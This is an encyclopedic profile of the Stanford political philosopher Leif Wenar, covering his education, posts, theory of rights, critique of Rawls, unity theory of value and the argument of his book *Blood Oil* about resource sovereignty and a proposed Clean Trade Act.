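# Leif Wenar: his career, his political philosophy and how he came to criticise effective altruism

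## Who is Leif Wenar, and where has he studied and taught?

Leif Wenar is an American political philosopher who teaches at Stanford University. He writes about rights, justice between countries and the trade in natural resources, the subject of his book *Blood Oil* (2016). Readers outside philosophy mostly know him for "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", an essay that WIRED magazine published in March 2024, around the time a court sentenced the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Eric Schliesser (2024) called the essay a mighty takedown and reported a fellow blogger's complaint that people were sharing it widely without soberly weighing its merits.

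Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces it to two small Oxford nonprofits that began work in 2009 and 2011. According to the critic Alice Crary in *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024), supporters in practice rely on randomized controlled trials or similar studies to choose cheap programmes with the largest measurable benefits.

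### Stanford, Hayek and (probably) Popper

Wenar received his bachelor's degree in philosophy from Stanford in 1987, according to *Leif Wenar*, The Murphy Institute's profile from his later fellowship at Tulane University. He then worked as an editor. With Stephen Kresge, general editor of the economist Friedrich Hayek's collected works, he edited *Hayek on Hayek* (1994). Hayek (1899–1992) shared the 1974 Nobel memorial prize in economics and was one of the twentieth century's main defenders of classical liberalism. The book combines his autobiographical notes with oral history interviews from several sources, according to Liberty Fund's *Hayek on Hayek*.

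Wenar may also have worked for the philosopher Karl Popper. According to AbeBooks' *Leif Wenar*, an author biography on a bookseller's site, he was Popper's research assistant before he went to Harvard. His Stanford biographies do not mention the job. The Hayek volume prints part of a letter with Popper's permission, so someone on the project was in touch with Popper, but this does not show that Popper employed Wenar. Although the claim rests on one unsigned paragraph, it is probably true, because the AbeBooks biography agrees with university records on his degrees and visiting posts.

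### Harvard

He went to Harvard to study with John Rawls, whose theory of justice dominated the field. While there, according to AbeBooks, he took classes with the economist Amartya Sen, led discussions for Michael Sandel's course on justice, and wrote a qualifying thesis on Karl Marx's theory of history. He wrote his doctoral thesis on property rights with Robert Nozick, a libertarian and philosophical ally of Hayek, and T. M. Scanlon. The Conversation names both men, while Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, names only Nozick. Wenar edited Hayek, wrote on Marx and completed his doctorate within about ten years.

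Wenar published an article on Rawls, "Political Liberalism: An Internal Critique" (1995), in the journal *Ethics* before he finished his doctorate. The Murphy Institute dates the doctorate to 1997, which is consistent with Wenar's description of it as new in 1998.

### What Rawls and Nozick disagreed about

Rawls (1921–2002) joined the Harvard faculty in 1962, and Nozick (1938–2002) settled there in 1969. Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, and Nozick answered it in 1974 with *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Much of Wenar's later work addresses questions these two books raised about who owns what and what a state may do to its citizens.

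Rawls and Nozick started from the same complaint against utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the greatest total benefit. A person may sensibly accept a small loss now to avoid a bigger one later. On Rawls's reading, the utilitarian applies this reasoning to a whole society and asks some members to bear losses so that others can escape larger ones. But the person who loses is not the person who gains. Nozick likewise argued that society is not a being that suffers a loss and then enjoys the reward. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out, a utilitarian can reply without imagining society as one large person. Reducing total losses might be rational wherever they fall, and doing so within a single life would then be one case of that general rule.

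Having agreed that persons are separate, the two men drew different conclusions. Rawls held that just principles are those that everyone would accept under fair conditions of agreement. One of them, the difference principle, favours the arrangement in which the worst-off do best. The encyclopedia entry on Nozick shows how this works with three possible distributions of income among three people (the last two columns follow from the others):

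| Distribution | A | B | C | Total | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

A utilitarian picks the second distribution, with its total of 39. The difference principle picks the first, because nobody there has less than 9.

Nozick objected that no one can judge justice from such a table. Suppose that in the second distribution A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In the first, B and C exploit A in the same way but only for one week a month, and in the third A is free. Anyone who learned this would want to judge the distributions again. A follower of Rawls can fairly answer that Rawls gives basic liberties priority over income, so he would reject the first two distributions before comparing any numbers. Still, the example illustrates Nozick's main idea, that the justice of a holding depends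 on its history. People own a thing justly if they properly acquired it when no one owned it, received it by a proper transfer from someone who justly owned it, or got it back to correct an earlier wrong.

Nozick's best-known argument for this concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He imagines that income is distributed by whatever rule the reader thinks fairest. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up $250,000 richer. Income no longer follows the rule, though nobody did anything wrong. To restore the fair distribution, the state would have to keep taking away what people freely gave. Nozick concluded that the state may protect life, liberty, property and contract but may not redistribute income.

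Nozick's theory is incomplete because he never stated the rules of proper acquisition, transfer or repair. G. A. Cohen, a critic, imagined a rolling pin that accidentally rolls from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour mistakes it for one lost long ago. No one has acted unjustly, but the neighbour surely doesn't own it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a misreading of Nozick, but one that shows how little he said about what does give a person title.

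Wenar himself wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls*. He stresses that Rawls, unlike a utilitarian, did not apply one principle to individual acts, constitutions and foreign policy alike. Rawls first found principles for a single self-contained democratic society, and only then for a society of nations. Wenar also explains Rawls's test of legitimacy, that citizens may use political power over one another only in ways that all of them, as free and equal, could reasonably endorse. In *Blood Oil*, Wenar applies both Nozick's question about title and Rawls's question about what people could accept to the oil under a dictator's territory.

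### Sheffield and the fellowships

Wenar thinks his education paid too little attention to justice beyond national borders. In Chillmon's *World-First Ethics*, an interview at Stanford, he listed Derek Parfit and Christine Korsgaard among his Harvard teachers, along with the names above, and recalled fearing that he would spend his career elaborating on their work. He said most of them had been thinking about justice within one country. As he left graduate school, poverty, inequality, climate change and war seemed to him to demand something else.

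According to The Conversation, Wenar had worked in Britain since 1997. He became Professor of Philosophy at the University of Sheffield, though his start date there is uncertain. His publications from this period reflect the change of interest he described: "Contractualism and Global Economic Justice" in 2001, "The Legitimacy of Peoples" in 2002, and "What We Owe to Distant Others" in 2003. He was also writing about what rights are. He published a long article on the subject in 2005 and was working on a book for Oxford University Press, *The Philosophy of Rights*, but Stanford's profiles of him list no book by that title.

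Two American fellowships gave him time for the international questions: one at the Murphy Institute's ethics centre at Tulane in 2003–04, and one in the Carnegie Council's programme on Justice and the World Economy in 2004–05. The second date comes from the Carnegie Council's *Leif Wenar*. By 2008 he had published "Accountability in International Development Aid", on a subject he would later raise in his criticism of effective altruism, and an article with Branko Milanovic on whether liberal peoples are peaceful. He was then a visiting professor at Princeton, where over the years he held posts in the politics department and at the University Center for Human Values.

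### King's College London, 2008 to 2020

In September 2008 Wenar took up a Chair in Ethics in the law school at King's College London, where he joined Timothy Macklem and Raymond Plant. According to *Wenar from Sheffield to King's College Law School* (2008), a notice on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, King's probably then had the strongest philosophers of any law faculty in London.

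Sources differ on the name of this chair and on how long Wenar held it. King's College London's *Professor Leif Wenar to sit on Policing Ethics Panel*, from spring 2014, calls him Chair of Ethics. The AbeBooks biography, which mentions an upcoming visit to Stanford in spring 2016, gives his title as Chair of Philosophy and Law, which he used from then on. King's seems to have renamed the post in between. The Stanford Daily's *Leif Wenar ’87 applies ethical truths in an imperfect world* (2025) says he was chair for "over two decades", but he arrived at King's in 2008 and left twelve years later, in 2020. The reporter may well have counted all twenty-three of his years in Britain.

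At King's he worked on the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on exports such as oil to suffer repression, civil war and slow growth. He founded the website cleantrade.org to press for changing the rules of trade in these resources, and published *Blood Oil* while he held this chair.

In April 2014 Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, set up an independent London Policing Ethics Panel led by the lawyer Lord Carlile, with Wenar as one of its four other members. The Mayor of London's *New policing ethics panel launches to examine key issues of concern* (2014) describes the panel's brief as examining the ethics of police decisions beyond what the law requires. The panel was to meet monthly, hold public hearings and publish its recommendations. Johnson had just agreed to support the Metropolitan Police's request to buy water cannon, and the panel's first task was to report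 by July on how officers might use them ethically. It was to consider surveillance and stop and search next.

Four years later Wenar was again listed as a member of a panel, this time under a new chair, the ethics consultant Suzanne Shale. According to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel to consider use of facial recognition technologies* (2018), one of its subjects was the police's use of facial recognition, which they had already tried at the Notting Hill Carnival. The other was how the police should choose which crimes to pursue, after their general government grant had fallen by nearly 40 per cent in real terms since 2010–11. This second subject has something in common with the question effective altruists ask about charity, since both concern how to divide limited money among many needs, although the police answer to a mayor and a public.

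He spent 2019–20, his last year in the King's post, as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). CASBS's *Leif Wenar* lists two 2020 articles under his name. One, written with Jérémie Gilbert, is about citizens' rights over natural resources. The other, "The Development of Unity", is an early sign of the theory of value he has worked on since.

### Stanford since 2020

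In April 2020 Leiter Reports announced that Wenar had accepted a senior offer from Stanford's philosophy department, and he started that September. He had previously returned to Stanford as a visitor, at its ethics centre and in the philosophy department. He is the Olive H. Palmer Professor in Humanities, with courtesy appointments in political science and law, and a senior fellow of the Woods Institute for the Environment.

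Wenar teaches many of the same subjects he writes about. According to Stanford University's *Leif Wenar*, he began in 2020–21 with the social contract tradition, a seminar on consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results) and an introductory course, Justice across Borders. The introductory course covers climate change, war, fast fashion and global poverty. He told The Stanford Daily that the United States has under 5 per cent of the world's population and asked, "Why should it take 95% of our attention?" In the spring of 2024, just after the WIRED essay came out, he taught Values and Consequences.

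He also became faculty director of the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which supports ethics research and teaching across the university. The faculty director helps to set the centre's direction, while an executive director, Anne Newman, oversees its programmes. Wenar seems to have taken over no earlier than 2022, because in his interview with Chillmon as the new director he mentioned Vladimir Putin using oil money to invade a neighbouring country. He named artificial intelligence, climate change and political polarisation as his priorities. His motto for the work was "world first", meaning that it should start from problems people already have. For example, a chemist who has invented a better test for toxic materials intends to make things safer, and an ethicist would ask whether terrorists could use the test to find more harmful materials.

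Wenar was directing the centre when The Stanford Daily profiled him in March 2025, and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Leif Wenar* still listed him as director in May 2026. He probably still holds the post in late 2026. There is no such doubt about his professorship, since the Stanford Philosophy Department's *Leif Wenar* lists him as holding the Palmer chair and working on "unity theory", his account of what is good in itself.

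## What has he argued about rights, justice and what is good in itself?

### Hohfeld's four elements

Wenar's work on rights starts from an observation by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) that people use the word "right" for four different things. *The Nature of Rights* (Wenar 2005) gives everyday examples of each.

A privilege is the absence of a duty. People generally have a duty not to operate dangerous machinery at high speed, and a driver's licence removes it. A person has a claim when somebody else owes her a duty. Matthew Kramer gives the example of a debt in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), where John has a claim that Mary pay him £100 if and only if Mary owes him a duty to pay it. A power is the ability, under some set of rules, to change what people may or must do. Someone who promises away a fortune gives the other person a claim and takes on a duty.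 A diner who tells the waiter to pour the wine without a tasting cancels the waiter's duty to offer a sample. A person has an immunity when somebody else lacks a power over her. A professor with tenure has an immunity against her university, which cannot take away her right to teach and do research.

In his entry "Rights" for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wenar compares most familiar rights to molecules because they combine several elements. A woman's right over her own body includes privileges to move it or keep still, and a claim that other people not touch it. She also has a power to waive that claim, for instance by letting a surgeon operate, and an immunity against anyone else waiving it for her.

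Breaking a right into its parts like this can settle an argument. Suppose a bookshop refuses to stock a controversial book, and the author complains that the shop has violated his right to free expression. That right normally consists of privileges to speak, plus claims and immunities that keep others from interfering. The author is instead asserting a claim to other people's help in spreading his views, which Wenar calls tendentious.

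### Control or well-being?

Philosophers widely accept Hohfeld's scheme, but they have long disagreed about what rights do for the people who hold them. Will theorists such as H. L. A. Hart say that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. On this view, a landowner has a right against trespassers because he can hold them to their duty to keep out or release them from it, which makes him, in Hart's phrase, "a small scale sovereign". Interest theorists such as Joseph Raz and Kramer say that rights serve their holders' well-being.

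Rights that nobody can waive are a problem for the will theory. The law does not let people give up their claims against enslavement or torture, so on this theory they have no right against either. Yet they would have a right against someone touching their left foot with a feather, because they can waive it. Children and people in comas cannot exercise control, so they would have no rights. Hart conceded that his theory suits only ordinary law, not constitutional rights. Hillel Steiner, another will theorist, looked for an official who does have the choice, such as a prosecutor who decides whether to charge a torturer. But then the right not to be tortured would belong to the prosecutor rather than the victim, which is not how people normally understand that right.

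The interest theory easily explains rights against slavery and torture, and the rights of children. It has trouble explaining a judge's right to sentence criminals, which exists to protect the public, not the judge. The same problem arises with a traffic warden's right to issue tickets and an army captain's right to order his unit into battle. Raz replied that protecting the judge's interest also protects the public's. Wenar answered that this only shows how little the judge's own interest could justify by itself. Kramer instead denied that a judge's power is, strictly speaking, a right. That saves the theory, but only by giving "right" a meaning that judges and the public do not share.

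### Several functions instead of one

Wenar argued in 2005 that rights have no single function. He counts a Hohfeldian element, or a combination of them, as a right only if it serves at least one of six functions. Hart had already shown why calling every element a right goes too far. A city council has no power to award a passer-by a pension, so the passer-by has an immunity against receiving one, but it would be odd to call that immunity a right.

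| Function | Example | Element |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from a general duty | A driver's licence | Privilege |
| Discretion over whether to act | A chess player may take a pawn en passant or leave it | Pair of privileges or powers |
| Authority to change what others may or must do | A judge sentences a criminal | Power |
| Protection against harm or paternalism | A child's right against abuse | Claim or immunity |
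| Provision in case of need | A child's right to a decent education | Claim |
| Performance of what an agreement or rule requires | An employee's right to her pay | Claim |

Under this theory, the immunity against a pension does not count as a right, because a pension does no harm. The theory also covers rights that both older theories leave out. For example, a judge who must impose a fixed sentence has the right to impose it, even though she has no choice in the matter and gains nothing from it.

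Wenar explained these six functions historically. Medieval churchmen, state bureaucracies and popular movements had all reshaped the concept of a right over nearly two thousand years, so he saw no reason to expect a neat result. He thought the older dispute had lasted because it was a proxy for a moral one. Followers of Kant wanted rights to be about freedom and welfarists wanted them to be about well-being, and each side presented part of the ordinary concept as the whole.

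Interest theorists have tried to treat Wenar's account as a version of their own. In *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, Frydrych (2019) builds on work by Kramer and Steiner to argue that Wenar's theories are versions of the interest theory. The claim is appealing because protection from harm and provision for need sound like ways of serving someone's interests. Wenar had already answered it in a footnote. He argued that if only the holder's own interests count, the judge is still a counterexample, and if anybody's interests count, almost every element qualifies as a right, including the immunity against a pension. This reply is convincing for anyone who thinks a theory of rights should match ordinary speech. Kramer and Steiner can accept the mismatch because matching ordinary speech is not their main task.

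### What people in a role want

A claim matches a duty owed *to* someone, but Wenar's 2005 article did not try to explain what makes a duty owed to one person and not another. He took this up in "The Nature of Claim-Rights" (*Ethics*, 2013). Schaab (2017), in *Why it is Disrespectful to Violate Rights*, calls the result the kind-desire theory and sets out its three conditions. First, some system of rules gives one kind of person a duty to do something to another kind, under those descriptions. Second, people of the second kind, as such, want the duty fulfilled. Third, it is appropriate to enforce the duty, other things being equal. When all three hold, the person of the second kind has a claim.

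Wenar uses "want" here to mean a reason that someone has simply by belonging to a kind, whatever she feels. A journalist, as a journalist, wants to keep her sources secret, even if this particular journalist would happily name them. Wenar identifies three sources of such reasons. Some roles carry duties, and people in those roles want to be able to carry them out. Other roles have no duties, but anyone who understands the role knows what it involves wanting. For example, someone who has been promised something wants the promise to be kept. Finally, members of natural kinds, such as human beings, children and animals, want what is in their interest as members.

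This covers the cases that the older theories could not easily explain. Babies belong to a kind with interests, nobody can resign from being human, and a journalist's right does not depend on what she gains from it. The first condition also rules out some false positives. Prisoners have a legal duty to stay in prison, and wardens presumably want them to. But the law does not describe this as a duty towards wardens, so wardens have no right that prisoners stay.

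In *Rights, Roles, and Interests*, Mullins (2019) replies in detail on behalf of the interest theory. His leading example is a parent's right to information about a child's medical treatment, which seems to exist for the child's sake. Mullins argues that duties are part of what a role is. It sounds paradoxical to say that John is a barrister but has no right to plead in court. He adds that worthwhile roles are good for the people who fill them. Being a parent matters to the parent's life, partly because it matters so much to the child, so the parent's own interest can be enough to justify the doctor's duty to share the information.

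This improves on Raz's reply, because the benefit to others now explains why the role is good for its holder instead of being added to the holder's interest afterwards. It requires a particular view of well-being, and Mullins accepts that his argument fails if only pleasure or satisfied desire counts. He also concentrates on claims, whereas the judge's right to sentence is a power. Mullins suggests that the law can still ascribe rights to a police officer who gets nothing from the job, where others believe that such roles benefit the people in them enough. That seems close to Wenar's view, on which the right comes with the role.

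Other critics doubt that desires of this kind explain much. The book chapter *Rights’ Elusive Relation to Interests* argues that people can create rights at will, by law or by promise, whatever the holder wants or needs. Simply holding a right gives someone a stake in its fulfilment. If so, the desire may come from the right rather than the other way round. The chapter concedes, however, that Wenar's theory comes very close to stating a necessary condition.

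Rowan Cruft questions whether Wenar's account can explain why violating someone's right seems to insult that person. On this account, owners have rights because of the social significance of ownership, which presumably rests on benefits to society as a whole, so it is unclear why theft disrespects the owner. Schaab replies that to respect people is to recognise their authority to make demands on others, and that a role can confer this authority whether or not it benefits its holder. Readers who do not already think of respect this way may still feel that the account leaves out something about the owner. Wenar himself meant to explain only when people ascribe rights, not what justifies them.

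Kramer has since continued the argument in a chapter of rejoinders to Wenar, *In defence of the interest theory of right-holding*. Preda (2026), reviewing Kramer's latest book, calls him the interest theory's foremost living proponent.

### Rawls and the unreasonable believer

Wenar's complaint that rights theorists had built their moral commitments into a supposedly neutral concept resembles one he had made about Rawls ten years earlier, in "Political Liberalism: An Internal Critique" (1995). Rawls wanted principles of justice that Catholics, Muslims, atheists and Kantians could each accept for their own reasons. He addressed these principles to "reasonable" citizens, who must propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They must also accept what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, his explanation of why sincere people who think carefully still disagree about religion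 and morality.

Wenar's critique is internal because he shared Rawls's aim. He argued that Rawls's second requirement for being reasonable, accepting the burdens of judgment, defeats that aim. Many believers think that God has made the truth plain and that people miss it through pride or inattention, rather than because the evidence is hard to read. Rawls's definition makes these believers unreasonable, even though they may be entirely willing to live with their neighbours on fair terms. Wenar wanted to remove the burdens of judgment from the theory, along with other parts that depend on a disputed philosophy.

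This definition matters because Rawls's test of legitimacy counts only what reasonable citizens could endorse, so those whom the definition leaves out have no say in whether the state treats them legitimately. A defender of Rawls can correctly reply that the burdens of judgment give believers a reason not to impose by law what they feel certain of, but believers may have other reasons, such as the thought that forced faith is worthless. Wenar seems not to have changed his mind. In a note to a 2020 lecture, he explained what Rawls meant by "unreasonable" using only the requirement of fair cooperation, and cited the 1995 article.

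### Unity theory

In 2005 Wenar warned that the search for one simple answer fails for rights, but added that nobody can know in advance whether it will fail for other concepts. He now thinks there is a simple answer to what is good in itself, meaning good for its own sake and not for what it leads to. He calls this answer unity theory.

His longest published statement of it appears to be *The Value of Unity* (2023), a 39-page article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. According to the summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 3* (2023), philosophers have conducted two debates side by side since antiquity, one about what is good in itself and one about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The same four theories have led in both:

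- Hedonists say that only pleasure is good. The traditional objection is Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many would refuse to plug in.
- Desire theorists say that it is good for people to get what they want. But people want things that are bad for them, or pointless things such as counting blades of grass.
- Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and critics ask what the items on the list have in common.
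- Perfectionists say that the good lies in developing characteristically human capacities. People also have a capacity for cruelty, which few would want to see developed.

Wenar believes that all four are wrong and share a mistake. He told The Stanford Daily that every great thinker had assumed that goodness comes to individuals, but that he had found, to his own surprise, that the way to understand it is "to model the problem as if all of us are one". On this view, what is good in itself is unity with the world, with each other and with ourselves.

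He had presented the idea in "The Development of Unity", his 2020 lecture in honour of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be. Wenar called hers the most plausible list available and argued that unity is the deeper explanation for it, one that many of the world's philosophical traditions share. Agreement among traditions is some evidence for the view, but "unity" is a broad word that may cover largely unrelated ideas.

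*Unity-Based Moral and Political Theory*, an undated and unsigned talk abstract that appears to be Wenar's, gives a more exact version. Satisfying desires has value to the degree that they converge with other people's desires, and cruelty, toleration and cooperation are three degrees of unity. An ordinary desire theorist has to count the satisfaction of a bully's wish to hurt a child as good, though the child's suffering outweighs it. On the convergence view, satisfying that wish has little value to begin with, because the child wants the opposite. Two friends who both want to build a boat, and build it, realise more value than two strangers who satisfy unrelated desires. The abstract also proposes a new form of consequentialism, whose ideal is "the maximum free unity of ends".

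Wenar gives up the separateness of persons, the premise that Rawls and Nozick both used against utilitarianism, so his theory is open to their objection about sacrificing some people for others. Unity theory can partly answer this objection, because a person sacrificed against her will does not share the ends of those who sacrifice her, and so the sacrifice itself reduces unity. But the theory maximises total unity, and a large group might become so much more united at one dissenter's expense that the total still rises. People with unusual tastes could also object that their satisfactions seem to count for less because few others share them. The strength of these objections depends largely on what "free" rules out. Wenar may settle this as he develops the theory, which the Stanford Philosophy Department describes as covering relationships and societies as well as individual lives.

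## What does "Blood Oil" argue, and what do its critics say?

Wenar is still developing unity theory, but he has worked out his argument about oil in detail. He first presented it in November 2006, published it as an article in 2008, expanded it into *Blood Oil*, and answered critics in a second book in 2018.

### Does oil make countries worse off?

Wenar (2007) began *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, a draft of the 2008 article, by explaining how the resource curse brings repression, civil war and slow growth. Whoever controls a poor country's exports of oil, gas or minerals gets a large income without taxing anyone, and can spend it on soldiers, informers and bribes. That income also gives others a reason to fight for control, and rebels who capture a diamond field can pay for an army. Because a few foreign experts can pump the oil, a ruler has little reason to educate his people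 or keep them healthy.

Wenar took his numbers from social scientists. Leonard Wantchekon surveyed 141 countries over forty years, measuring resource dependence by the ratio of primary exports to national income. He found that a 1 per cent rise in dependence went with a rise of nearly 8 per cent in the likelihood of authoritarian government. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler estimated that a typical civil war in a poorer country costs about $54 billion, or two and a half times the country's initial annual income. Nigeria received about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, yet the share of Nigerians living on a dollar a day rose from 36 per cent in 1970 to almost 70 per cent in 2000. The richest 2 per cent earned as much as the poorest 17 per cent in 1970 and as much as the poorest 55 per cent by 2000.

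The Nigerian figures show that most people got nothing from the oil, but not how Nigeria would have fared without it. According to Gochberg's (2017) review, Wenar argues in *Blood Oil* that the oil curse depends on how strong the citizens are when the oil arrives, including how far they trust one another and their government. He never claimed that oil always ruins a country. Norway has plenty and governs itself well, while Eritrea has little to sell and a repressive government.

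Political scientists disagree about how far oil itself causes these problems. According to Gochberg, sceptical research grew quickly around the time the book appeared. Some sceptics think that a country's underlying institutions explain both its dependence on oil and its bad politics, in which case cutting off the oil money might not help even in the long run. *What Our Dollars Fuel*, Pelc's 2016 review, adds that resource wealth was associated with slight increases in democracy during the Cold War. Wenar had written that making judgments beyond the reach of current empirical techniques "is one role of the theorist". Pelc replied that if theorists call for a boycott of half the world's oil reserves, their claims have to fit the evidence.

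Pelc is right about that, but he also points out that the dispute concerns a worldwide average and that the curse can still be obvious in a single country. His example is Equatorial Guinea, which is also Wenar's favourite. Teodoro Obiang had already ruled it as a dictator since 1979 when prospectors found the large oil deposits in the 1990s, so oil did not create his dictatorship, but it did make him much richer.

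### From ownership to stolen goods

Wenar's remedy depends on the claim that a country's resources belong to its people. In *Blood Oil* he calls this principle popular resource sovereignty. He argues that if Russia secretly ran a diagonal pipeline under Alaska, Americans would say it was taking their oil, and that they would be just as angry if their own president declared the Alaskan reserves his personal property. He finds the same principle in international law. Article 1 of the two main human rights treaties says that all peoples may "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources", and by 2007, 151 of the 192 members of the United Nations had ratified at least one of them. The principle does not require a national oil company, because a people can choose to let private owners have the oil.

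Owners decide whether to sell. A thief who takes a watch from a nightstand can hand it to someone else but cannot make that person its owner. The right to sell is a power in Hohfeld's sense, and anyone other than the owner needs the owner's authorization to use it. Governments normally say that they sell on the people's behalf. Wenar does not ask whether the people of a given country really agreed, which would be hard to find out. He asks whether they could have agreed, and sets three minimal conditions:

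- The owner must know about the sale.
- The owner must be able to stop it by objecting, without severe costs.
- The seller must not be subjecting the owner to extreme manipulation.

These conditions answer the dictator's most likely defence, that his people have consented by keeping quiet. Silence can be consent when a chairman asks a meeting for objections, but not when he tells objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, an example Wenar borrows from the philosopher A. John Simmons. In practice the conditions require a little press freedom, a channel for complaints such as petitions or an advisory assembly, and enough law to protect peaceful protesters from torture or death. Wenar deliberately asked for no more than this, because he thought the philosopher Thomas Pogge's proposal that only democratic governments could sell a country's resources would disqualify even Kuwait's relatively decent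 monarchy.

Wenar measured the conditions using scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates every country from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on political rights and on civil liberties. A 7 on either scale meant that nobody in the country could validly sell its resources. He admitted that Freedom House leans conservative, but the United States government already used its scores to decide which countries received aid, so American companies could hardly claim to be unaware of them. In the 2006 survey, Burma, Libya, North Korea and Sudan scored 7 on both scales, and Equatorial Guinea scored 7 on political rights. By this test, the United States was importing more than 600 million barrels of stolen oil a year, or 12.7 per cent of its oil imports.

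A regime might reply that its people are too poor or too divided to decide, so someone must sell the oil for them. Wenar answers that the law lets one person act for another who cannot, but strictly forbids the agent to profit. A president who collects hundreds of millions while most of his people live on a dollar a day fails that test too.

### One barrel from Equatorial Guinea

Wenar's complaint is easiest to see by following a barrel from the seabed off Equatorial Guinea to an American petrol station.

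| Stage | Rule that settles ownership today | Owner on Wenar's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Oil under the seabed | Article 1 of the human rights treaties | The people of Equatorial Guinea |
| Obiang's regime sells it to ExxonMobil | International custom, backed by Equatorial Guinea's own law | Still the people |
| ExxonMobil ships it to the United States and sells it | American commercial law, which accepts the company's title | Still the people |
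| A driver buys the petrol | American commercial law | Possibly the driver |

The first sale is the one that matters. By custom, states treat whoever has coercive control of a country as entitled to sell its resources, although no treaty establishes this rule. Obiang and the company buying from him can also agree that Equatorial Guinea's law, as interpreted by judges he has chosen, will decide whether he had the right to sell. A foreign court normally accepts that choice of law unless it conflicts with public policy. After the first sale, American law protects each new owner. In Pelc's parallel example, a Congolese militia digs up minerals that end up in an American teenager's phone, and an American court will enforce the teenager's ownership of the phone.

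Wenar calls the custom "might makes right" because Obiang's only qualification for selling the oil is his ability to hurt people who object. He quotes Pogge's comparison between a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse and a group that overpowers an elected government. Both can sell what they seize, but the gang's customers never become the owners, while courts everywhere will protect those who buy the country's resources from the group. The custom also encourages further violence. In *We All Own Stolen Goods* (Cato Unbound, 2008), Wenar recalls that businessmen paid mercenaries in 2004 to replace Obiang with a puppet who would send them the oil money.

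Ordinary commercial law treats watches more strictly. Someone who takes goods by stealth has no title to pass on, so even an innocent buyer doesn't own them. Someone who obtains goods by threats or deception has a "voidable" title, which the original owner can cancel, but anyone who buys the goods in good faith before that happens becomes the new owner. An executive who buys a Rolex at a department store acts in good faith, but one who buys it from an unshaven man with several watches in his coat does not. ExxonMobil is like the second executive, because it knows how Obiang governs.

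But most drivers don't know where their petrol came from. If Obiang got the oil by threats rather than stealth, they may well own the petrol under the good-faith rule. Wenar opened his Cato essay by telling readers, "You very likely own stolen goods," but on his own account of the law, the charge is stronger against the oil company than against its customers.

### What the book adds

Wenar made the test more demanding in *Blood Oil*. Gochberg lists four conditions: citizens must have reliable information about their resources, give their authorization without being forced, be able to discuss the matter freely, and be able to dissent without extreme consequences. The book also used a stricter measure. According to Pelc, it fails countries that Freedom House labels "Not Free", including many that score better than 7, and counts 27 resource-dependent exporters that fail. More oil therefore counted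 as stolen. An article on the same argument in Informed Comment (2018) put the amount at over half of all the oil in global trade.

The book also gives the custom a new name, "effectiveness", and a longer history. *Clean Trade, Anti-Paternalism and Resources' Entitlement* (Gentile 2017) quotes Wenar's summary of the rule: "whoever can seize it can sell it". Traders once applied the same rule to people. Armies applied it to territory and to plunder, which the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius still treated as a right of the victor in the seventeenth century. Today a victorious army must protect the enemy's cultural treasures. Giving up such rules can be expensive. Wenar cites an estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

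These cases show that states sometimes abandon a profitable rule on moral grounds. They are weaker evidence that abandoning this one would free anybody. A country that stops trading in slaves stops committing the wrong itself, but if it stopped buying Obiang's oil, he would still be in power and could still sell the oil to others.

Wenar first proposes that each importing country pass a Clean Trade Act banning trade in resources from countries that fail the test. The act could also keep those who sell such resources out of the importing country's property market, stock exchange and courts, according to Petra Gümplová's *Russia’s Blood Fossil Fuels* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2022). As Gentile quotes him, Wenar is asking Westerners to enforce "their own principles, within their own borders". His proposal does not involve invading other countries or ordering their governments to change.

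His second proposal, the Clean Hands Trust, which he had already described in the 2007 draft, deals with countries that keep buying. Suppose the United States stops buying Sudanese oil and China buys $3 billion worth. The American government puts tariffs on Chinese goods until it has collected $3 billion, and holds the money in trust for the people of Sudan, who receive it once the country meets the minimal conditions. If China buys another $2 billion of oil, it faces another $2 billion in tariffs. In effect the oil costs China twice as much, provided that Chinese exporters and not American shoppers bear the tariffs. Wenar noted that the government might have to collect more than $3 billion to ensure that China bears the full amount. Other countries could set up their own trusts, but together the trusts would collect no more than the value of the oil.

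In a footnote, Wenar presents the trust as a way to apply Nozick's principle that people should get back what others wrongly took from them. He also expected it to gain powerful supporters, because American manufacturers would lobby for the tariffs and banks would want to hold the money.

### Would the oil simply go elsewhere?

A reviewer for Standpoint (2016) thought the plan would fail because despots would sell to China, India or another unsentimental buyer. Wenar agrees that boycotts alone have this weakness, and he proposes the trust to address it. In 1997 the United States barred its energy companies from dealing with Sudan's government, but Sudan sold its oil to others, including China. From 1999 it earned about $500 million a year, much of which it spent on arms.

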